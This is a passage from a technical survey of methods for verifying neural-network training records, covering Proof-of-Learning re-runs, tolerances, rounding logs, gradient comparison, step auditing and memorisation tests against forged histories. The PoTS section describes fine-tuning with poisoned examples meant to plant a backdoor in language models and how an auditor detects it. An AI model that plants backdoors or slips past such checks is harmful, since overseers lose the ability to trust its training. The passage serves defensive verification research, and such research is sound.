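A history can look like ordinary training even if the claimed batches would never have produced it. To check whether they did, the verifier has to re-run some of the training. Proof-of-Learning, by Jia and colleagues, limits the re-running to selected stretches between neighbouring checkpoints, normally those with the largest updates.

### How a re-run works

For a stretch of $k$ steps that begins at step $t$, the verifier does the following:

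1. Load the recorded checkpoint $W_t$, along with the optimiser's running averages if it keeps any.
2. Fetch the training examples that the record lists for the next $k$ batches, and check them against the recorded signatures.
3. Repeat the $k$ steps with the recorded learning rates and other settings, which gives the verifier's own weights $W'_{t+k}$.
4. Measure the re-run error, $\varepsilon_t = \lVert W_{t+k} - W'_{t+k} \rVert$.
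5. Reject the record if the error exceeds the tolerance $\delta$.

Each re-run starts from a recorded checkpoint rather than the verifier's own earlier result, so noise from one re-run can't carry over into the next.

The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint that includes them is three times as large as the weights alone. If the trainer saved only the weights, the verifier would have to restart the averages from zero. The verifier's first training steps would then differ from the original ones, and an honest record could fail the check.

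If the run has $E$ epochs, the verifier re-runs $Q$ stretches in each, and one training step costs $C_{\text{step}}$, the total cost is about

$$C_{\text{verify}} \approx E \cdot Q \cdot k \cdot C_{\text{step}}$$

The verifier needs a much larger share of the data than of the computation, because each epoch sorts the examples into new batches. With $S$ steps per epoch, the expected share of the dataset that it has to see is

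$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

If the verifier re-runs one step in each of 200 epochs with $S = 390$, it sees 40% of the examples while repeating only 0.26% of the training. If it repeats 10% of the training, it sees almost all of them. A trainer with confidential data therefore can't protect most of it by allowing only short re-runs.

### Where the tolerance has to lie

Jia and colleagues require the tolerance to lie between the largest error that an honest record produces and the reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$, which separates two models trained independently:

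$$\max_t \varepsilon_t < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

The verifier would reject honest trainers because of rounding noise if its threshold were below the lower limit, and would accept a checkpoint from an unrelated model if it were above the upper limit. The gap between the limits depends on the length of the re-run. In the ResNet-20 measurements mentioned earlier, the error for a single step was 0.001 of the reference distance, so the upper limit was about a thousand times the lower one. For the whole run, the error was 0.955 of the reference distance, which leaves almost no gap. With deterministic operations, it was 0.569.

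However, a tolerance near the upper limit would be far too generous. When Jia and colleagues re-ran single steps of their 50-step forged histories, the error was 0.048 of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50. A tolerance of 0.5 would satisfy the rule but accept both forgeries. The reference distance works as a sanity check, but the verifier should set the tolerance only a little above the honest error.

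Jia and colleagues also suggest using the average length of a few gradient updates as the tolerance. That seems unwise when the trainer saves a checkpoint after every step, because the tolerance would then be about as large as the movement the verifier is checking, and the check could hardly distinguish an update from no update.

### Why the error grows

Let $e_t$ be the difference between the verifier's weights and the recorded ones after $t$ steps of a re-run. For plain SGD, one more step turns it into approximately

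$$e_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, e_t + z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the new rounding noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss surface curves. The error usually shrinks where the surface curves upward, because both sets of weights move toward the same low point. It grows where the surface curves downward, because the two sets move apart, and where the surface curves upward so sharply that each step overshoots the low point.

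Even slow growth matters over many steps. An error that grows by 1% per step is about 1.1 times as large after 12 steps, but 48 times as large after an epoch of 390 steps. The error levels off only when the two networks are roughly as far apart as unrelated ones.

Jia and colleagues explain the problem through entropy, which here measures how many different routes the training could take. They prove that if every step adds independent noise, the entropy grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially. This is why nobody should expect to repeat a long run exactly. But the tolerance depends on how far apart the routes end up, which the proof doesn't show.

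Their measurements suggest that curvature causes much of the error. If training only added up independent errors of 0.001, the total after 78,000 steps would be about $0.001\sqrt{78{,}000} \approx 0.28$. Rounding in the published 0.001 could raise this to about 0.42 at most. The measured error was 0.955, so training must have amplified the early errors.

The verifier therefore needs checkpoints that are close together, but they can be more than one step apart. When Jia and colleagues saved once an epoch, the error for ResNet-20 stayed below 0.569, the error that deterministic operations gave over the whole run, and training lost no speed or accuracy. They also varied the learning rate in re-runs of 12 steps. The error changed little until the rate reached 1, where it rose sharply, probably because training had become unstable.

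### The room inside the tolerance

Later researchers forged records that pass this check with less computation than training takes. A verifier can't reject an error that hardware might have caused in an honest training run, so it has to accept every error of that size, whatever the cause.

The permitted errors can also add up, because each re-run takes the recorded checkpoint as its starting point. If a history has $m$ stretches, the recorded path can differ from genuine training by up to $\delta$ in each of them, or $m\delta$ in the worst case. To keep that total below the reference distance, the verifier needs

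$$\delta < \frac{d_{\text{ref}}}{m}$$

The limit is 0.005 of the reference distance for 200 stretches and 0.000013 for 78,000 single steps. The one-step error of 0.001 is about 78 times the single-step limit, so no tolerance for single steps could meet this strict condition and still let the honest record pass.

The condition is probably stricter than necessary, since it assumes that all the errors point the same way. But it shows why small tolerances for each stretch can add up to a large tolerance for the whole run. A verifier can address this by reducing or removing the noise, or by using a measure that separates noise from false work better than weight distance does.

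### How small honest errors can be

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) measures the noise in single training steps. The experiments repeated each recorded step ten times and kept the largest error. They covered four small networks, from a classifier with 1,601 weights to an image network with 5.7 million, all at a learning rate of 0.01.

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the error was never more than about one millionth. The errors are absolute distances between weights, not fractions of the reference distance. Varying the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten. Larger networks did not consistently have larger errors, and the transformer, with about 658,000 weights, had a larger error than the image network almost nine times its size.

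Number formats mattered more. Many trainers use mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format to save time. The table gives the largest errors in millionths.

| Network | Weights | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, census data | 1,601 | 4.2 | 122 |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 | 66 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 47 | – |
| VGG-mini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 74 | 597 |

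The bfloat16 format keeps fewer digits than float16 (7 binary digits after the leading one, instead of 10), which is consistent with its larger errors. For LeNet, moving from 32-bit arithmetic to bfloat16 raised the error from about $10^{-8}$ to as much as $10^{-5}$ at a batch size of 100.

In the worst case above, errors of $10^{-8}$ could add up to at most 0.0008 over 78,000 steps, while errors at the largest bfloat16 value for LeNet could add up to about 5. Two unrelated random initializations of a network that size with $\sigma = 0.05$ would be about 18 apart. A verifier who wants a small tolerance should therefore prefer 32-bit training, although it is slower.

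Changing the GPU had a smaller effect. For LeNet, repeating a step on the same model of GPU gave an error of about $10^{-8}$, and switching between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100 raised it to $10^{-7}$. With deterministic operations, the error fell to exactly zero on the same GPU but rose to $10^{-6}$ between the two. The deterministic setting therefore helps a verifier greatly when the hardware matches, but is a slight hindrance otherwise.

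Drift over longer periods also varies widely. Srivastava and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in the GPU used and found an average weight distance of 1.1. Models trained on the same data in a different order were 133.2 apart, so hardware noise was less than 1% of that distance. Jia and colleagues, however, found drift close to the full reference distance. The experiments used different networks, software and reference distances, so a verifier should measure the noise for the specific training run rather than rely on a figure from either paper.

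*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* recommends setting the tolerance no higher than the errors measured in honest re-runs. It also tests records in which every example in a batch was false. A tolerance set as recommended would have rejected all of them, because their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest error in an honest re-run for 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times for bfloat16.

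That is encouraging because it suggests some published forgeries succeed only when the tolerance is carelessly set. But the experiments checked single steps, where the noise in honest re-runs is smallest. The errors were also smaller when only part of a batch was false, so the check is less sensitive to a record that misstates a few examples.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues remove the noise instead of allowing for it. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. A difference can remain when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

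For example, if the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the GPU of the auditor (the party repeating the training) computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 for the trainer and 3 for the auditor. The trainer therefore records "down" in a log, so that the auditor also rounds 2.5001 down to 2.

If the auditor copied every rounding decision, new errors would arise. Suppose the trainer computes 2.9999 and rounds it up to 3, while the auditor computes 3.0001. Ordinary rounding would give the auditor 3, but rounding up as the trainer did would give 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the value is close enough to the halfway point, and otherwise records "ignore".

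With the log, two honest parties get exactly the same weights, so the tolerance can be zero. They can compare hashes instead of sending each other whole checkpoints. A hash is a short value that changes if even one bit of the weights changes. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first stretch of training on which the parties disagree, and a judge then has to re-run only that stretch. For 15,640 checkpoints, the search takes about 14 comparisons.

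Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The costs were moderate in time and high in storage:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the trainer | 17% | 38% |
| Extra time for the auditor | 29% | 69% |
| Compressed log per training step | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made per step | about 25 | about 21 |

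The baseline for the extra time is the same training without rounding or logging, so the percentages may leave out the time added by using 64-bit arithmetic.

The log for GPT-2 takes less than 1/140 of the storage that Srivastava and colleagues calculate for saving the model at every step. For ResNet-50, logging takes about as much storage as saving the model at every step, because its 23 million weights take about 92 MB, nearly the same as the log for one step. A run of 100 epochs in batches of 64 would produce about 7 terabytes of logs. Convolutional networks have few weights relative to the number of intermediate values they compute, so logging suits them poorly.

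Almost all of this storage is wasted, because the auditor needs only about two dozen of the millions of recorded decisions. Nobody yet knows how to predict which ones. Coarser rounding may help. When Srivastava and colleagues kept 27 bits instead of 32, the auditor needed no corrections, but the coarser rounding slowed training.

The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run, so the scheme is limited to cases where someone already has reason for suspicion. A verifier could presumably also use the logs to re-run selected stretches exactly, if the trainer kept the checkpoints as well as their hashes. This would require little computation, as in Proof-of-Learning, but with a tolerance of zero. A dishonest trainer would still have a little freedom in choosing the rounding directions, but only between neighbouring values that honest hardware might have produced.

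### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, a scheme by Su and colleagues, is for customers who send their training to a provider whose hardware they don't control. The verifier re-runs a stretch of training in the usual way, then computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the recorded ones, using the same batch for both. It compares the two gradients entry by entry instead of measuring the distance between the weights.

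If the two sets of weights differ by a small amount $e$, their gradients differ by approximately

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(W + e) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(W) \approx H e$$

where $H$ again describes the curvature of the loss. Two errors of equal length can therefore give very different results. An error in a direction where the loss curves steeply produces a large gradient difference, and an error in a flat direction produces hardly any. The comparison is more sensitive to changes that affect what the model has learned, at least on that batch. A change that matters only for other inputs could still lie in a flat direction, and Su and colleagues limit their claims to deviations that show up in the gradient.

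They also replace the single distance with a profile of percentiles. In a gradient with a million entries, the Euclidean distance is 1 whether one entry is off by 1 or every entry is off by 0.001. The percentiles distinguish the two cases because the median difference is zero in the first and 0.001 in the second.

The limits come from running a short piece of honest training and repeating it on several kinds of GPU. The largest differences between these runs give each percentile an absolute limit and a limit relative to the size of the gradient. Su and colleagues triple the limits for safety, and a stretch fails if its profile exceeds any of them. For one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, sampling 200,000 of 24.9 million gradient entries reduced the time to compute a profile from 7.3 seconds to 0.035 seconds.

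They calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The tests also included an image classifier (ResNet-152), a text classifier (BERT-large) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). They usually trained and checked only a small part of each network, but one test on Qwen3-4B covered about a billion weights.

The limits rarely rejected honest training. Even without the safety factor, limits calibrated on 100 steps rejected at most 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps (0.433%). Su and colleagues also tested limits that included the factor under settings they had not calibrated for. Changing the GPU caused no false rejections, and changing the layers trained or the input length led to false rejection rates of at most 0.1%. The highest rate was 1.1% of honest stretches, when the dataset changed from mathematics problems to general instructions.

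The check also caught every stretch in which the trainer skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed at lower precision than agreed or altered the input data. The gradient differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limit, so a verifier hardly needs a sophisticated test to detect them.

A harder experiment assumed a trainer who knows the check and steers the model toward 100 chosen wrong answers as far as possible without failing it. The table gives the percentage of those answers that changed at each checkpoint interval. The weight-distance check used the largest error from re-running honest training as its tolerance.

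| Model and check | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, weight distance | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, weight distance | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152, weight distance | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These answers were the easiest to change because Su and colleagues chose cases where the wrong answer was already a close second. The percentages would be lower for answers the models were sure of. Still, a tolerance at the level of honest noise was not enough for ResNet-152 even with a checkpoint at every step, and longer intervals between checkpoints made the weight-distance check worse for every model.

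The gradient check therefore permits much longer intervals between saves, which reduces storage. Su and colleagues modelled a run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million weights of Qwen3-4B. Saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. If a committee of five re-runs a random 5% of the stretches, verification raises the total computation by 14.3%. By their estimate, recording rounding decisions would add 4.75 times as much computation and need about 1,149 times as much storage.

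Those savings come with a lower chance of detection. A random 5% sample misses a single false stretch 95% of the time. To address this, Su and colleagues have the trainer pay a deposit, which it forfeits if any audited stretch fails. For the modelled run, the deposit has to be about $493 if the committee checks 5% of the stretches, and about $256 if it checks 10%. This may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but it would do little to deter someone who values the deception more than the deposit.

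The limits also remain empirical. Honest gradient differences are largest early in training, so limits calibrated there are looser than necessary later. A verifier could calibrate again partway through the run, though this would take extra compute. A practical advantage of gradient comparison over rounding logs is that a verifier can apply it to an existing record, as long as the record contains the checkpoints, data and optimiser state.

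### Repeating only the last layers

The re-runs described so far take place after training has finished. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose checking each step as soon as the trainer has taken it. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), is for teams in which one person trains a language model and another, the auditor, supervises. The auditor can stop the run at the first bad step, before it uses more computing.

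To reduce the compute needed for frequent checks, the auditor updates only the output layer and perhaps a few layers before it. It starts from the same weights as the trainer, runs the reported batch through the whole network, and computes gradients only for those last layers. It then measures the Euclidean distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's. The auditor sets the threshold for this distance from the spread of distances in honest runs.

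For a single step of SGD, freezing the early layers does not change the update to the late ones, because all the gradients in a step depend on the weights before the step. From the second step on, the trainer's early layers have changed while the auditor's are still frozen, so the auditor's results differ from even an honest trainer's for reasons other than rounding. With Llama-3.2-1B, detection weakened as the number of steps between checks rose from one to four.

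Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using batches of 16,384 tokens. In the dishonest runs, the trainer reported clean data but had used some poisoned examples meant to plant a backdoor. The auditor compared the distance in these runs with that in honest runs, where the ratio should be close to 1.

For three of the four models, the ratio rose noticeably when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, this took 50% when the auditor checked only the output layer, but checking a few earlier layers as well made smaller amounts detectable. In Falcon3-1B, one of the other models, these extra layers held only 3.7% of the weights. Unreported steps were easier to detect than false data. The distance with three unreported steps was more than three times the distance with a single poisoned step.

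A check took at least a third as long as a training step, so checking every step would add at least 33% to the computation. The auditor can save time by checking only random steps, but it may then detect a problem later or not at all.

Seddik and colleagues report ratios but not error rates, so the method's reliability is hard to judge. A ratio of 2 would be convincing only if honest training rarely produced ratios that high. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, which avoids most of the noise that affects the other methods. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a network and normally leaves the output layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining or larger models.

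## Looking for the claimed data in the weights

A verifier can normally re-run only part of a history because doing so takes a lot of computation. It takes much less to test whether a checkpoint shows traces of the data the trainer claims to have just used. A network that has recently trained on some examples should do slightly better on them than on similar examples it has never seen. If the checkpoint didn't come from that training, there is no reason to expect such a difference.

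Choi and colleagues built a test on this idea for verifiers who can see the training data. Chang and colleagues' verifier, who lacks that access, works in the opposite direction by constructing artificial data from the checkpoints. The verifier then judges the history by how well new networks learn from the artificial data.

### Measuring recent memorisation

To measure how well a network with weights $W$ remembers an example $x$, Choi and colleagues compare its loss on $x$ with its average loss on a validation set $V$, which consists of similar examples that the trainer kept out of training:

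$$M(x, W) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathcal{L}(v, W) - \mathcal{L}(x, W)$$

A positive value means that the network does better on $x$ than on typical unseen data. That may only mean that $x$ is easy, so the change from one checkpoint to the next is more informative:

$$\Delta M(x) = M(x, W_{i+1}) - M(x, W_i)$$

Suppose the loss on a text falls from 3.30 to 3.20 during the interval when the trainer claims to have trained on it, while the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15. The network improved by 0.10 on the text, but 0.05 of that was general progress, so $\Delta M$ is 0.05.

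To find out when the network trained on the data, the verifier computes the average $M$ of each interval's claimed examples at every checkpoint. In a genuine history, this average should peak at the first checkpoint after the claimed interval and then decline gradually as the network forgets the examples. A peak somewhere else suggests that the network trained on them at another time, and no peak suggests that it never did.

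Choi and colleagues found this pattern when they trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which made 18 intervals of about 490 million tokens each. The pattern also appeared in a run that went through the data twice. They used a run with a different random order to confirm that the pattern depends on when the network sees the texts, not on the texts themselves.

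They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, whose developers released the exact data order. The checkpoints came from different parts of the training runs of models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models. In the smallest model, it had almost disappeared by the end of training, but in the largest it was still clear at the last few checkpoints.

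Choi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect late in training to the shrinking learning rate. This could be a problem for runs in which the rate falls to zero, because the last batches barely move the weights and probably leave very little trace. The checkpoints just before the final model also matter most in a dispute over who trained it.

### How many examples the verifier needs

Most examples show the effect, not just a few that the network memorized unusually well, so a small random sample is enough. Choi and colleagues usually sampled 1% of each interval's data, and sometimes 0.1% was enough.

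They propose a simple significance test for the claimed data order. The verifier computes $\Delta M$ for training examples drawn at random from the whole dataset and finds the median. It then draws $n$ examples from the data claimed for the interval and counts how many are above that median. If the claimed data have no special connection with the interval, each example has a 50% chance of being above it. The p-value for a count of $t$ is therefore

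$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(n, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge t\right]$$

With 100 examples, a count of 60 gives a p-value of 0.028, and a count of 70 gives 0.00004. In the GPT-2 experiment, 1% of an interval is about 4,800 texts of 1,024 tokens. With that many texts, even 53% above the median would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so the test can detect a very faint effect. The verifier can also add the counts from all intervals to test the whole order at once.

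A low p-value here supports the trainer's claim, whereas in the tests on the first checkpoint it is a reason to reject. A high p-value doesn't prove forgery, since the effect may be too weak to detect in the sample. Choi and colleagues recommend repeating the test with more examples and then investigating further, for example by re-running the interval.

The test can be used to find the interval in which the network trained on an example, but not when in that interval. The trainer therefore has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch. Many trainers of image classifiers save only one, so every interval contains the entire dataset and the verifier has no interval without the example for comparison.

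Choi and colleagues estimate that checking every interval takes 1.3% as much computation as the training. For each interval, the verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% as many examples as the interval contains. Two sets are for the claimed data, at the checkpoints before and after the interval, and the others are for validation data and random training data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same example, so the total is $4 \times 0.01 / 3$, or about 0.013, of the training computation. Using the same amount of computation to re-run part of the training would leave nearly all the intervals unchecked.

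### The choice of comparison data

These comparisons are valid only if the claimed data and the comparison data are alike except in when, or whether, the network trained on them. Suppose a trainer uses news articles first and computer code later. During the first interval with code, the network will improve on all code, including files it hasn't seen. If the validation set is mostly news, the claimed code files will have a high $\Delta M$ even if the network never trained on them.

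*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), which develops tests for memorisation in generative models, makes the same point about methods that compare suspected training data with held-out data. It says the held-out data must be a random split, and cites an argument by Zhang and colleagues that without such randomisation nobody can prove an example was in the training data.

A verifier therefore shouldn't accept a validation set that the trainer picked by hand. Choi and colleagues take the validation set from the end of a random ordering of the full dataset, with a seed that the trainer can't choose freely. This works for a trainer who shuffles all the data and plans for verification, but many existing records have no such set. Some developers also deliberately change the mix of data during training, in which case the verifier would need a separate random split of each kind of data.

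### Estimating how much data the trainer skipped

If a trainer used only part of the data claimed for an interval, the average $\Delta M$ would still be positive, so Choi and colleagues look at the examples with the lowest values. They find the value below which a small share $p$ (say 10%) of the validation examples fall, then compute the share $b$ of the claimed examples that fall below it.

If the trainer skipped a random fraction $\kappa$ of the claimed data, the skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so a share $p$ of them should fall below the cut-off. Let $b_0$ be the share of the examples really used that do so. Then

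$$b = \kappa p + (1-\kappa)\, b_0 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \kappa \le \frac{b}{p}$$

With invented numbers, let $p$ be 10% and $b_0$ be 0.2%. If the trainer used everything, the ratio $b/p$ is 0.02. If the trainer skipped half, $b$ is 5.1% and the ratio is 0.51, just above the true fraction. The limit is tight when the network remembers almost every example it used, because $b_0$ is then close to zero. (The published definition has an inequality the wrong way round and would count the highest values instead of the lowest, but the text makes the intention clear.)

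In the GPT-2 experiments, the ratio distinguished intervals of honest training from ones in which the trainer had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. The limit was also tight for honest training of the two larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest. For the largest model, the limit was still about 0.05 when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the test doesn't require very frequent checkpoints.

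A high ratio doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, because it is only an upper limit. A small model that memorizes little would have a high ratio even after honest training. Choi and colleagues therefore use it to decide which intervals to re-run. The estimate can also be too low, because of sampling error or because the skipped examples were not typical. For example, the network will improve even on a skipped text if it closely resembles others that the network trained on.

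### False records that the test caught and missed

Choi and colleagues tested a GPT-2 history that switched from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weight distance at the join was an obvious outlier, as in earlier experiments by Jia and colleagues. The memorisation test gave a second, independent sign of the switch. A genuine checkpoint still shows some memorisation of data from several intervals back, but the checkpoints after the join showed no memorisation of the data claimed for the intervals before it.

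The test also detected checkpoints that no training had produced. In the GPT-2 and Pythia histories that contained them, the validation loss looked normal from one checkpoint to the next, so a verifier who checked only performance would not have noticed them. But the usual peak in $M$ for the most recent data was missing, and sampling 1% of the data was enough to see this.

Undeclared extra data are much harder to detect. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more data from GitHub to one interval of a GPT-2 run and reported only the original data. The memorisation test showed no difference from an honestly reported run, which makes sense because the network had trained on everything in the record and the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about.

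The extra training moved the weights further than usual in that interval, and re-running confirmed the discrepancy. If a trainer replaced declared data with undeclared data, the total amount of training would look right, but the test for skipped data could reveal the substitution. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that neither approach would catch a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals.

Liu and Sharma ran the test as a baseline for their own scheme and also found that it couldn't reliably detect added data. Su and colleagues applied a version of it to 10-step stretches of fine-tuning, and small targeted changes to the training passed as easily as with no check. The test fell short in both cases because it confirms that the network learned from the declared data but can't show that nothing else influenced the weights.

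The memorisation test can only check for texts that the tester has, which matters more to a regulator than in an ownership dispute. A regulator may want to know whether a developer trained on texts about cyber-exploits, and a dishonest developer would leave those texts out of the record. The test can confirm the rest of the record, but to detect the missing texts the regulator must either already have a copy to test or rely on weight distances and re-runs.

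### Constructing data from the checkpoints

The scheme by Chang and colleagues requires no training data from the trainer. The verifier receives the checkpoints and a program that carries out the claimed training method, and needs some test data of its own. The scheme uses trajectory matching, a technique from data distillation, where the aim is to replace a large dataset with a small artificial one that trains a network almost as well.

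After checking the first checkpoint in the usual way, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Create a small set $S$ of artificial images.
2. Pick a random stretch of the history, from checkpoint $W_i$ to checkpoint $W_{i+K}$.
3. Start from $W_i$ and train on $S$ by the claimed method, which gives the weights $\tilde{W}_{i+K}(S)$.
4. Adjust the pixels of $S$ to reduce the distance $\lVert \tilde{W}_{i+K}(S) - W_{i+K} \rVert$.
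5. Repeat from step 2 with other stretches. Chang and colleagues did this 300 times.
6. Train several new networks on the finished set, from fresh random starts, and measure their average accuracy on real test data.

If the history is genuine, real images caused the changes in the weights, so artificial images that reproduce those changes should contain some of the same information. A network trained on these artificial images should recognise real images fairly well. If something else caused the changes, the artificial images may still reproduce them, but they should be less useful for training.

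The training data stay with the trainer, but the method works only because checkpoints reveal something about the data. A trainer with very sensitive data may therefore want to limit who sees the checkpoints too.

### The information-theoretic argument

Chang and colleagues support the scheme with a theorem about mutual information. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain a quantity $X$ is, and the mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once $Y$ is known. For forgeries that use real data but a manipulated training method, the theorem states that

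$$I(D;\, W_i, \dots, W_{i+k}) > I(D';\, W'_i, \dots, W'_{i+k})$$

where $D$ and the checkpoints on the left come from the honest record, and those on the right from the forged one. In other words, an honest path reveals more about its data.

The proof uses the fact that each checkpoint depends on the past only through the one before it, so the information can be added up interval by interval. Given $W_j$, the next checkpoint is uncertain because of the choice of data and because of hardware noise. Knowing the data removes the uncertainty about the update $A_j(W_j, D_j)$ and leaves only the noise. The total is then

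$$I(D;\, W_i, \dots, W_{i+k}) = \sum_{j=i}^{i+k-1} H\big(A_j(W_j, D_j) \mid W_j\big)$$

The honest record therefore has more mutual information if its updates vary more with the data. To argue that they do, Chang and colleagues make two assumptions about forgers who want to use less computation than honest training:

- A method that gets from an honest start to the target weights with less computation has to make use of the target weights.
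- Finding data that make a training step produce a chosen update takes more computation than running the step, unless the step produces the same update whatever the data.

Under these assumptions, a forger can save computation only by using updates that depend at least partly on something other than the data.

The assumption about the target weights is plausible because separately trained networks end up far apart, so even a much more efficient method would be very unlikely to arrive at the same weights by accident. This is a better reason than the one Chang and colleagues give, which is that an honest trainer would already be using the most efficient method available. That is often untrue. The assumption about finding data rests on the general observation that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Chang and colleagues also cite evidence that finding such data usually takes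 much more computation than a training step, but there is no proof that this always holds.

The theorem is weaker than it looks because it assumes its main claim. Chang and colleagues argue informally that a manipulated method has lower entropy, write this as an inequality, and then use it in the proof without deriving it from the assumptions.

One step of the proof is also not true in general. It treats the entropy of the update plus the noise as the sum of their separate entropies, on the grounds that the two are independent. But if two fair coins each count as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each has one bit of entropy and their sum has only 1.5 bits, because either coin could be the heads in a total of 1. The step is valid if the noise is so small that the verifier could always tell the possible updates apart. Otherwise the formula gives only an upper limit on the mutual information, and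 comparing two upper limits doesn't show which of the true values is larger.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the test will work. Nobody can measure the mutual information directly, because the checkpoints have too many dimensions. Chang and colleagues compare training to a noisy communication channel, in which the data are the message and the checkpoints are the received signal. The more information gets through, the better a receiver can in principle reconstruct the message. But even if a lot gets through, trajectory matching with a few hundred images may fail to reconstruct it.

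The theorem also doesn't cover records with no suitable training data behind them. For these, the only argument is that any data that reproduce the path will probably not look like real data. The case for the scheme therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

### Results with different numbers of images

Chang and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of the six combinations, they compared one honest record with seven forged ones, including kinds that had passed earlier checks. They trained three new networks on each artificial set and divided the average accuracy for the honest record by the average accuracy for the best forged one. A ratio above 1 means the verifier picks the right party.

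The sets had 10, 100 or 500 images for CIFAR-10, and 100, 500 or 1,000 for CIFAR-100. A dash means the matching failed to converge.

| Network and data | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Three-layer CNN, CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
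| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest sets, the honest record scored highest every time. (For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a separate breakdown in the paper gives 1.16 instead of 1.30, which doesn't change the outcome.) With smaller sets, the verifier would have picked a forger in six of the ten cases that converged, including all five on CIFAR-10. For the three-layer network, the best forged record scored almost twice as high as the honest one.

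Chang and colleagues explain that a larger set has to capture more detail from the path, and forged paths have less of it. That fits the table, but in a real dispute nobody knows beforehand how many images are enough. A verifier who used 100 images for CIFAR-10 would have got the wrong answer with no warning. A sensible precaution would be to add images until the ranking stops changing, although larger sets need more computation and even a stable ranking could be wrong.

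Some of the winning margins are also small. A ratio of 1.07 could mean an average accuracy of 45% against 42%, and three networks may be too few to show that such a small difference is real. Six correct choices are not very strong evidence either, because a method that picked the right party three times in four would get all six right about 18% of the time.

In five of the six combinations, the closest rival was the forged record whose training most resembled honest training. The others usually lost by much more, in one case by a factor of 10.8. Chang and colleagues say that the length of the forged history made little difference. But in one case the ratio was 6.55 for a longer history and 1.69 for a shorter one of the same kind, so length can affect the margin considerably even if it didn't change the winner.

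The ratios were generally higher for larger networks and for CIFAR-100, which Chang and colleagues take as a promising sign for commercial models. But the trend comes from only three image classifiers, and language models pose additional problems. The verifier can change a pixel slightly to improve the match, but it can't change a word slightly. The matching also requires training the full network repeatedly, which would take a great deal of computation for a model with billions of weights. Chang and colleagues mention possible methods for handling text and reducing the computation, but didn't test them.

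### A ranking is not a verdict

The verifier in this scheme accepts the record of the claimant with the highest score and sets no minimum that a genuine record has to reach. The accuracy of the new networks depends on the architecture, the data and the number of artificial images, so an average of 30% might be good for one model and poor for another.

This is enough to settle a dispute in which one party really did train the model. But if the real owner doesn't come forward and two forgers claim the model, one of them will win unless the checks on the first checkpoint reject both. If there is only one record, there is no other score to compare with its own, and that score alone doesn't show whether the record is genuine.

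A verifier could set a baseline by honestly training several models with the claimed settings and scoring their histories the same way. That would take several times as much computation as the original training. The verifier would also need suitable training data, a need the scheme was meant to avoid.

The scheme is therefore of little use to a regulator or a reader of a research paper, who normally has only one record to judge. The memorisation test suits them better because it compares the claimed data with other data rather than with a rival's record. The trainer has to make the data available, but the verifier needs to examine only about 1% of them, as long as the verifier chooses which 1%.

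## Fixing the history while training runs

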